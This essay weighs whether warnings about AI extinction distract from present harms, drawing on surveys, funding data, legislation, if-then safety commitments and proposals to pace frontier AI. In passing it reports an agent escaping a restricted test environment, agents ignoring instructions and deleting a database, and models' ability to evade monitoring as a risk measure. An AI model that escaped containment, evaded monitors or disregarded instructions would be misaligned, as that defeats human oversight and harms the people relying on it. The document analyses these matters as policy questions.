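The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but mostly didn't make them take present harms less seriously. In the first study, they made people take present harms more seriously. The only result that supports the distraction claim is a fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the rated impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, found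 a slight rise. Simply averaged, the two results give a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be a very small distraction even if it were real.

Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps they didn't fully imagine the catastrophe, or a ten-point scale was too limited to show how much worse they thought it would be.

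The main limit of these experiments is that participants didn't have to choose between risks. They could rate both extinction and job losses ten out of ten, but a minister can't spend the same afternoon on both. Participants also saw only five headlines, whereas Mollick worries about the effect of a whole society continually talking about one subject. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that they count against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leave open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Hoes made a more careful claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that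 discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

An analysis from late 2023 examined Google searches before and after a burst of publicity about extinction from AI in spring 2023, using a simple statistical model to account for general interest in AI. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by about 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence is weak because other events could have influenced both kinds of search, but it shows little sign of a general loss of interest in present harms.

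Worry about extinction has also grown among American liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If fear of extinction crowded out other fears, liberals should have become less worried about AI's other effects. Polling the same people about jobs and bias in both years could test this directly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) offers only a hint, since its question covered AI's risks in general. It found that 53% of Democrats thought them very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

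### Which warnings people find persuasive

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used a method that forces people to choose between messages about AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times in all. The researchers wanted to find out what would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

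Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, but still placed fourth out of six in that group.

Three messages per theme is a small sample. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the whole mental health score. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than acting on it. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. But the result agrees with the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. The public is more sympathetic to concerns about employment than to concerns about extinction when the two are set directly against each other.

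Institutions don't necessarily follow the same order. In June 2025 Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public gives an issue low priority, officials and organised interests mostly decide the policy. A small number of well-placed people could therefore turn a government's attention to superintelligence without changing any voter's mind. Any distraction from present harms is more likely to occur in government than among the public.

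### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that two colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing AI, said more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Within a week the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had all called for AI development to slow down.

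Bonilla (2026), who writes for a conservative media watchdog, reports in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that the warnings led the evening news on all three networks. He thought ABC's and NBC's coverage was hysterical. An evening news programme has a fixed length, so the story must have displaced something, but probably not another story about AI, since most news is about other things.

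News outlets kept covering present harms. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September, Lennard (2026) argued that the warnings were suspiciously timed, because they came as people of different political views were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She supported this with newspaper articles from the previous two weeks. Those articles show that AI companies had bad publicity to escape, but also that journalists were covering the backlash. In November, Axios, which had reported the warnings prominently, published both Mollick's complaint about them and the Burning Glass estimate of missing office jobs.

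Public concern about present harms also remained high. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but that they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that same month that respondents were concerned about jobs and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Worry about AI's impact was also growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

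Stories about present harms might still have been more common without the warnings. To find out, researchers would have to count stories by subject before and after 8 September. Piper and Pearman (2026) assembled the kind of collection this would need for *The Many Morals of AI*, which covers 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used language models to identify the moral of each story and found that North American coverage was especially cautionary. But a cautionary story can be about lost jobs or extinction, so their result doesn't show how much coverage each harm received.

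### Money and skilled people

Loi and colleagues object that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This takes money from people harmed by AI today only if they would otherwise have received it. The funder's other main causes include global health and farm animal welfare, so it would more probably have spent the money on malaria nets than on an investigation of hiring software.

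Funding for work on present harms has also grown. The analysis from late 2023 found that the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021, then a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, after the publicity about extinction. Its support for an institute founded by Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of that publicity, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. In October 2025, ten foundations, including several from the 2023 group, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme that covers areas such as work, education and democracy.

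So the total is not fixed. These figures rule out the simplest account, in which safety research takes money that used to go to other work, but they can't show how much the same groups would have received if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

The two concerns are more likely to compete within a single budget. Loi and colleagues give the example of AI that manipulates its users' emotions, which researchers may neglect if much of the money for alignment goes to work on extinction risk. In that case, one committee may be choosing between a proposal on emotional manipulation and a proposal on extinction.

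There is less evidence on whether work on superintelligence draws skilled people away from work on present harms. There must be some competition, because a young machine-learning researcher who could study either fairness or control can't do both full-time. But safety is still a very small part of AI research, so both fields have plenty of room to recruit from the rest. Some work also serves both purposes. For example, research into why a team of AI agents misses patients with sepsis addresses both a present harm and the question of how people might keep control of such teams.

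Loi and colleagues also describe how expertise can reach lawmakers. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a technology specialist with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading a series of forums on AI policy. The placement probably gave people worried about extinction better access to the Senate, but only one of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios. Others dealt with the workforce, elections and privacy.

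### Legislative time

Competition should be easiest to find in legislatures, because a legislature can't raise more time the way a charity can raise more money. For each political effect that critics attribute to talk of extinction, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it takes effort away from present harms. They find that the evidence often goes against the critics. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as advanced models.

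Events in California in 2025 fit the distraction claim better. Governor Newsom signed a bill requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans, and vetoed one that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. But the legislature had found time to pass both bills. Employers had lobbied against the workplace bill, and Newsom objected that it was too broad. He also signed a law on companion chatbots, after the suicides of several teenagers had caused alarm about them.

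O'Sullivan accepts that Biden's order mentioned civil rights and labour, but objects that its most forceful obligations fell on developers of very large models. This is a fair criticism of the order's balance. President Trump, whose administration wanted less regulation of AI in general, revoked the whole order in January 2025. Workers and people worried about superintelligence both lost protection as a result.

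Britain provides a clearer example of an institution dropping work on a present harm. When the government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it planned to test models for biased outputs as well as for abilities that might lead to loss of control. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

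The trade-off was real, because the institute's staff could have spent some of that time testing for bias. But most of the new priorities had little to do with superintelligence. Fraud and child abuse are present harms, and the weapons and cyberattacks would come from people misusing AI. The institute also kept its research on loss of control, and later that year it helped launch the Alignment Project, a fund for research on controlling advanced AI. Critics can fairly point out that it kept this work while dropping bias as a priority. But the political climate may explain the choice better than any fear of extinction. Three days before the announcement, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety.

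### Whether companies escape scrutiny

Loi and colleagues argue that superintelligence is a convenient risk for AI companies to discuss, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Meanwhile, the companies can look responsible by paying for safety research. Lennard, writing from the left, and Bonilla, from the right, share this suspicion. Lennard thinks the warnings help billionaires avoid answering for known harms, while Bonilla sees a campaign for regulation that would favour the existing companies.

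Swoboda and colleagues reply that companies with dangerous products usually play down the danger, as tobacco and energy companies did. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would be taking a strange risk by telling the public that its product might kill everyone. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers alleging that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. Similarly, Coxon, who had just given up his job, said that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

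AI companies still seem to have faced scrutiny after the September warnings. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell at the time. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

However, safety standards for advanced models don't help everyone. A company could welcome them while still fighting rules about hiring software or pollution from its data centres. This is the most plausible form of the claim about scrutiny, and it doesn't depend on whether executives are sincere. To support it, critics would need to show that regulators or courts were more lenient about present harms because companies had warned about future ones.

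### Assessing a risk and arguing about its politics

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, think the two sides are often discussing different things. Some people want to know how likely and how bad a harm would be, while others want to know who gains power or loses attention when people discuss it. A warning can be useful to a company and still be correct. Talk of superintelligence could also take attention from present harms even if superintelligence were certain to arrive.

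They recommend borrowing from ordinary risk management. A chemical company may face toxic spills this year and, later, an economic change that makes its whole business impossible. Competent managers would plan for both, match the effort to the size of each risk, and check that the response to one didn't undermine the response to the other. They could also recognise a risk and decide to tolerate it for now, so listing extinction as a risk doesn't commit anyone to spending heavily on it.

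In their illustration, runaway AI has a low probability and a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but does less damage overall. They offer these positions only as examples, and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would give runaway AI a higher probability. The method is useful because people have to say where they would place runaway AI and why.

Sætra and Danaher write that if public and regulatory attention really is scarce, someone might conclude that it is right to suppress some ways of talking about risk. They want people to examine whether attention is that scarce, not assume it. They also accept that some critics, who regard the choice of which risks to list as political from the start, will refuse to take part.

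The analysis from late 2023 ended with the suggestion that the argument about distraction was itself a distraction, because it would disappear if people agreed on the size of the risks. But Mollick accepts that people should worry about catastrophe and still thinks it gets too large a share of the conversation. Agreeing on the risks would narrow the dispute, but people would still have to decide how to divide their time.

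### Whether present harms crowd out later ones

Attention to present harms could also draw attention to superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, but they advise campaigning on jobs and children instead, because those subjects move people. They found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letters and the international summit of 2023. Searches rose in late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. They hope that anger about such harms will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risks.

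A campaign against present AI harms might also make loss of control less likely if the resulting laws gave inspectors access to AI companies or made the companies liable for serious damage. But a law that only keeps children away from companion chatbots would still let a company hand its research over to AI. The campaign could then achieve its goal and use up the public's interest in regulation without reducing the risk of losing control.

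Newsom's 2024 veto shows how concern about nearer harms can count against a measure aimed at later ones. He worried about the burden on California's AI companies, but he also objected that the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as disruptive. The bill's supporters could reply that regulating one kind of danger doesn't prevent lawmakers from regulating another.

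Environmental policy is a more hopeful precedent. Air pollution contributes to about one death in ten worldwide, yet climate change gets much of the international attention. Santosh Harish, who works on air pollution, doesn't think climate change has distracted from it. He says rich countries began to care about the climate after they had controlled their air pollution, and poor countries never forgot about theirs. Dealing with the nearer harm first worked for rich countries, but cleaning their air took decades, which is more time than there would be if superintelligence arrived in the early 2030s, as some people expect.

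## Policies that do not depend on knowing the date

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while forecasters still disagree, sometimes by decades, about when people could lose control of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

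Governments can also act too early or too late on present harms. If a government had built a large retraining programme in 2016 because Andrew Ng expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years, few people would have enrolled. But a government that waits for total employment to fall will do nothing for graduates who can't find a first job this year.

A useless rule wastes money and may protect the firms that have learned to comply with it, but a legislature can repeal it or give it an expiry date from the start. If rules come too late to prevent a permanent loss of control, no one can undo the result. This difference favours acting early where a rule is easy to reverse, especially where it produces evidence that later decisions will need.

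Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology, few policymakers saw a reason to act, and nobody knew enough to design the right policies. Anthropic and other safety advocates therefore pressed for measures that would keep options open, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on AI's effects on work. He concedes that these are not enough. The value of some measures also depends more on when superintelligence arrives than that of others. Better labour data is useful whenever it comes, but export controls could backfire if it comes late.

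### Hedging without betting

Toby Ord makes that point about export controls in his Forethought essay. The controls may slow China for a few years, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips.

Ord advises hedging by giving early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for it. He compares a minister who picks whichever credible date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear would be no better, since that probably won't happen until events are under way and only the crudest responses are still possible.

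A small calculation shows how far a hedge should go. Suppose that 100 researchers are available today and that AI has a 20% chance of arriving early. Another 100 people will join the field later, in time to help only if AI arrives late. Assume also that returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, and that work on one case doesn't help with the other. If x people prepare for early arrival, the best division is the one at which an extra person adds as much to either problem:

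0.2/x = 0.8/(200 − x)

This gives x = 40, so 40% of today's researchers should prepare for early arrival, although it has only a 20% chance of happening. If 400 people will join later instead of 100, the same calculation assigns all 100 of today's researchers to early arrival and leaves later arrival to the recruits. If the recruits never come, nobody will be preparing for later arrival. That is more likely when everyone in the field is too busy preparing for 2028 to train anyone.

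Ord suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be making this mistake, though he isn't sure, because nobody can see the whole range of their work. He therefore advises governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival, and specialists to take late arrival more seriously. By 2035 other companies might lead the field, unemployment might be 10% or higher, and voters might support regulation that no legislature would pass today. Specialists who had staked their reputations on an earlier date might have lost their influence. He advises them to avoid claims that would discredit them if AI came late, and to be less willing to compromise their values for the sake of whoever runs companies and governments now.

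He also defends slow projects. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for the chance that superintelligence arrives early.

### Commitments that wait for a sign

Another way to act without a date is to agree in advance on what will happen if a particular sign appears. This requires a sign that people can check, someone to check it and an action to follow. Governments already use this method to extend unemployment benefits without having to predict a recession. An American state must pay up to 13 extra weeks when at least 5% of insured workers are claiming benefits and that rate is at least 120% of its average for the same weeks in the previous two years.

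Even this well-tested rule could miss much of AI's effect on work. The Burning Glass Institute attributes the shortfall in white-collar jobs to hires that employers never made. People who have never had a job generally can't claim unemployment insurance, so the rate could stay below 5% while thousands of graduates looked for work.

AI developers use similar "if-then" commitments for dangerous capabilities. For instance, a company might promise to strengthen security before release if a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A comment carried by the news agency AAP on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* praises this approach but warns that frameworks for managing AI risk are still immature and have few quantitative benchmarks.

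A commitment of this kind prevents the harm only if

time from sign to danger > time to detect the sign + lead time of the safeguard.

Suppose a warning sign would appear a year before dangerous AI at the old rate of progress. If checking for it takes eleven weeks, as long as METR spent at Anthropic, and installing the safeguard takes another six months, the safeguard is ready in about eight and a half months, which is soon enough. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the year shrinks to a little over six months, and the safeguard is about two months late. A safeguard against an irreversible event may be useless by then, whereas unemployment benefits delayed by two months still help the people who receive them.

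One remedy is to act when a warning sign is expected, rather than wait for it to appear. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market flotation, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast gives more warning than waiting for a test result. But the forecast comes from the company that would bear the burden of acting on it, and outsiders can't easily show that the company should have changed its forecast sooner. METR had already thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, so the November declaration may have come months late.

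A company can also withdraw its promise. Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The argument is serious, but it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. A company has the most to lose by stopping when its models are becoming very powerful, which is also when the promise matters most. By the time Anthropic met its acceleration threshold in November, it was no longer bound to stop on its own.

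Companies still hold back voluntarily. By its own account, OpenAI responded to an agent's escape from a restricted test environment by pausing work on its strongest models in September, including both training and tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A delay of that length is useful for finishing a safeguard that is nearly ready but does little for one that takes years.

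A promise would be easier to keep if it bound competitors too. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so any signatory can do what Anthropic did in February.

### Buying time

Hedging and if-then commitments both take the speed of AI development as given. Slowing development would leave more time for every safeguard, whenever superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on the agreements that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The company said that the leading developers would have to take part and that each would need a credible way to show it had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician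 who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine.

The following month, employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories wrote that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

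The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with very different forecasts can support it. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 loses little if governments learn by 2029 how to verify a slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reproduces a comparison by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth likens pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least unless someone can turn the engine off.

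In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. He still rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits of AI. VandeHei and Allen report that his proposals include government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

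The faster AI development became, the more the wait would slow it. If a company now takes four months to produce each generation of models, a three-month wait cuts its output from three generations a year to about 1.7. If AI later shortens those four months to one, the same wait cuts output from twelve generations a year to three. Nobody has to forecast when that acceleration will happen. The rule would need a careful definition of a new model, since a company could otherwise avoid the wait by making many small improvements to an old one.

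David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that the largest developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. In September he had told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that worry about AI was becoming a panic.

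The point about fixed costs is sound. A $10 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Lawmakers could meet the objection by applying the rules only to the most capable models, though VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, because if only the leading companies had to wait, their smaller competitors would gain time to catch up.

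Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, distrusts Amodei's proposals for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wants regulation and agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself. His objection applies more to voluntary accords than to a law with independent enforcement.

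### What a limit would measure

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

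One proposal is to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. A limit set this way could take effect whenever a model's perplexity fell to the chosen level, whether in 2027 or 2040.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements the week before Altman and Brockman's essay. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) welcomes shared measures but finds three problems with basing a limit on loss. Loss describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and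 gets feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. Finally, he worries that a limit on the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

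Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reach a similar conclusion from outside the companies in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think freezing perplexity for a few months would help, but less than other ways of slowing development. One of their examples of how the limit could be gamed is a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Four measures would be harder to game than one, but companies would have to agree on all four, and they have not yet agreed on a limit for any of them.

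Slowing frontier AI development would reduce present harms less than it would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. An employer could still use existing models instead of hiring junior staff, and a welfare agency could still let them make its decisions. Eth observes that almost everyone who signed the July letter wants useful AI products to keep spreading. Workers would benefit mainly because more capable models would reach their employers later.

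### Measures that both camps can support

Some measures would be worth taking whether the concern is near-term harm or superintelligence. Baum proposed three in a 2016 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Researchers should value benefit to society above technical progress for its own sake. They should also study how to stop machines from causing side effects, which might include a military drone killing civilians now or a stock-trading superintelligence attacking people later. Governments should build the expertise to make good AI policy, which was difficult because technology companies paid so well and many people in the industry distrusted regulation.

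Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term work support each other in both research and government. A method that explains a model's decisions could help someone whose loan application a bank has rejected, and might later help engineers check a far more capable system. The institutions governments create for today's AI will also affect how they can deal with later systems.

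People don't have to settle their differences to cooperate on such work. In a 2021 paper, *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept the same policy for different reasons. For example, two people can vote for a law protecting an endangered species, one for the species' own sake and the other because it might yield a medicine. Stix and Maas suggested that protecting public debate from AI-driven manipulation is one area where the two camps could work together.

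Agreements between people who worry about bias and people who worry about superintelligence can break down once somebody has to fill in the details. Both groups can support a public testing institute, but its staff can't test for everything. When British ministers narrowed their institute's work in 2025, they dropped the tests for bias but kept the research on loss of control. Each group's concerns would be better protected if the law that set up an institute listed the harms it must test for.

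The table compares five measures that people have proposed for one problem or the other.

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against loss of control | Main competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Finds bias and unreliable agents | Finds dangerous abilities and weak oversight | Testers' time |
| Incident reporting | Exposes wrongful decisions and damage by agents | Supplies warning signs for if-then commitments | Little, once an office exists |
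| Weapons treaty | Protects civilians | Keeps people in decisions to use force | Diplomats' time |
| Alignment research | Makes current agents more reliable, if it studies them | Addresses the main technical problem | Research money and skilled people |
| Wage insurance | Replaces part of the pay that displaced workers lose | Little direct use | Public money and legislative time |

Outside testing and incident reporting are the best policies for reducing both superintelligence risk and near-term harms. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators report incidents and monitor how well people oversee its AI agents, and Amodei welcomes American steps towards an incident hotline with China. But a reporting duty that applied only to advanced AI companies would have missed Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic. To address both kinds of harm, the duty would also have to cover public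 agencies and employers that delegate decisions to software.

A treaty on autonomous weapons that required a person to approve each attack would help prevent loss of control, because governments would still need people who could refuse. It would do nothing about a superintelligence that escaped from a company's computers. A treaty on the pace of AI development would need many of the same diplomats, so foreign ministries might have to choose which to negotiate first.

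Alignment research on why current agents ignore instructions could prevent both near-term harms, such as an agent deleting another database, and a later disaster. Theoretical work on machines that don't yet exist addresses only the later risk, and it competes for researchers who might otherwise study fairness or reliability.

Wage insurance is the clearest example of a policy that addresses only present harms. When workers lose a job and have to take a lower-paid one, it pays them part of the difference in wages. If it covered half the difference, someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year. Because payments depend on actual losses, the scheme needs no forecast, but it offers nothing to graduates with no earlier wage to insure. It would also fail if demand for human work dropped permanently, because people can claim only after finding another job.

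Wage insurance and outside testing hardly compete for money. Insuring a million such workers would cost $7.5 billion a year, while an inspectorate with 500 staff, at $300,000 each including overheads, would cost $150 million, or 2% as much. The two measures are more likely to compete for legislative time, though California's legislature passed bills on both advanced models and workplace software in 2025.
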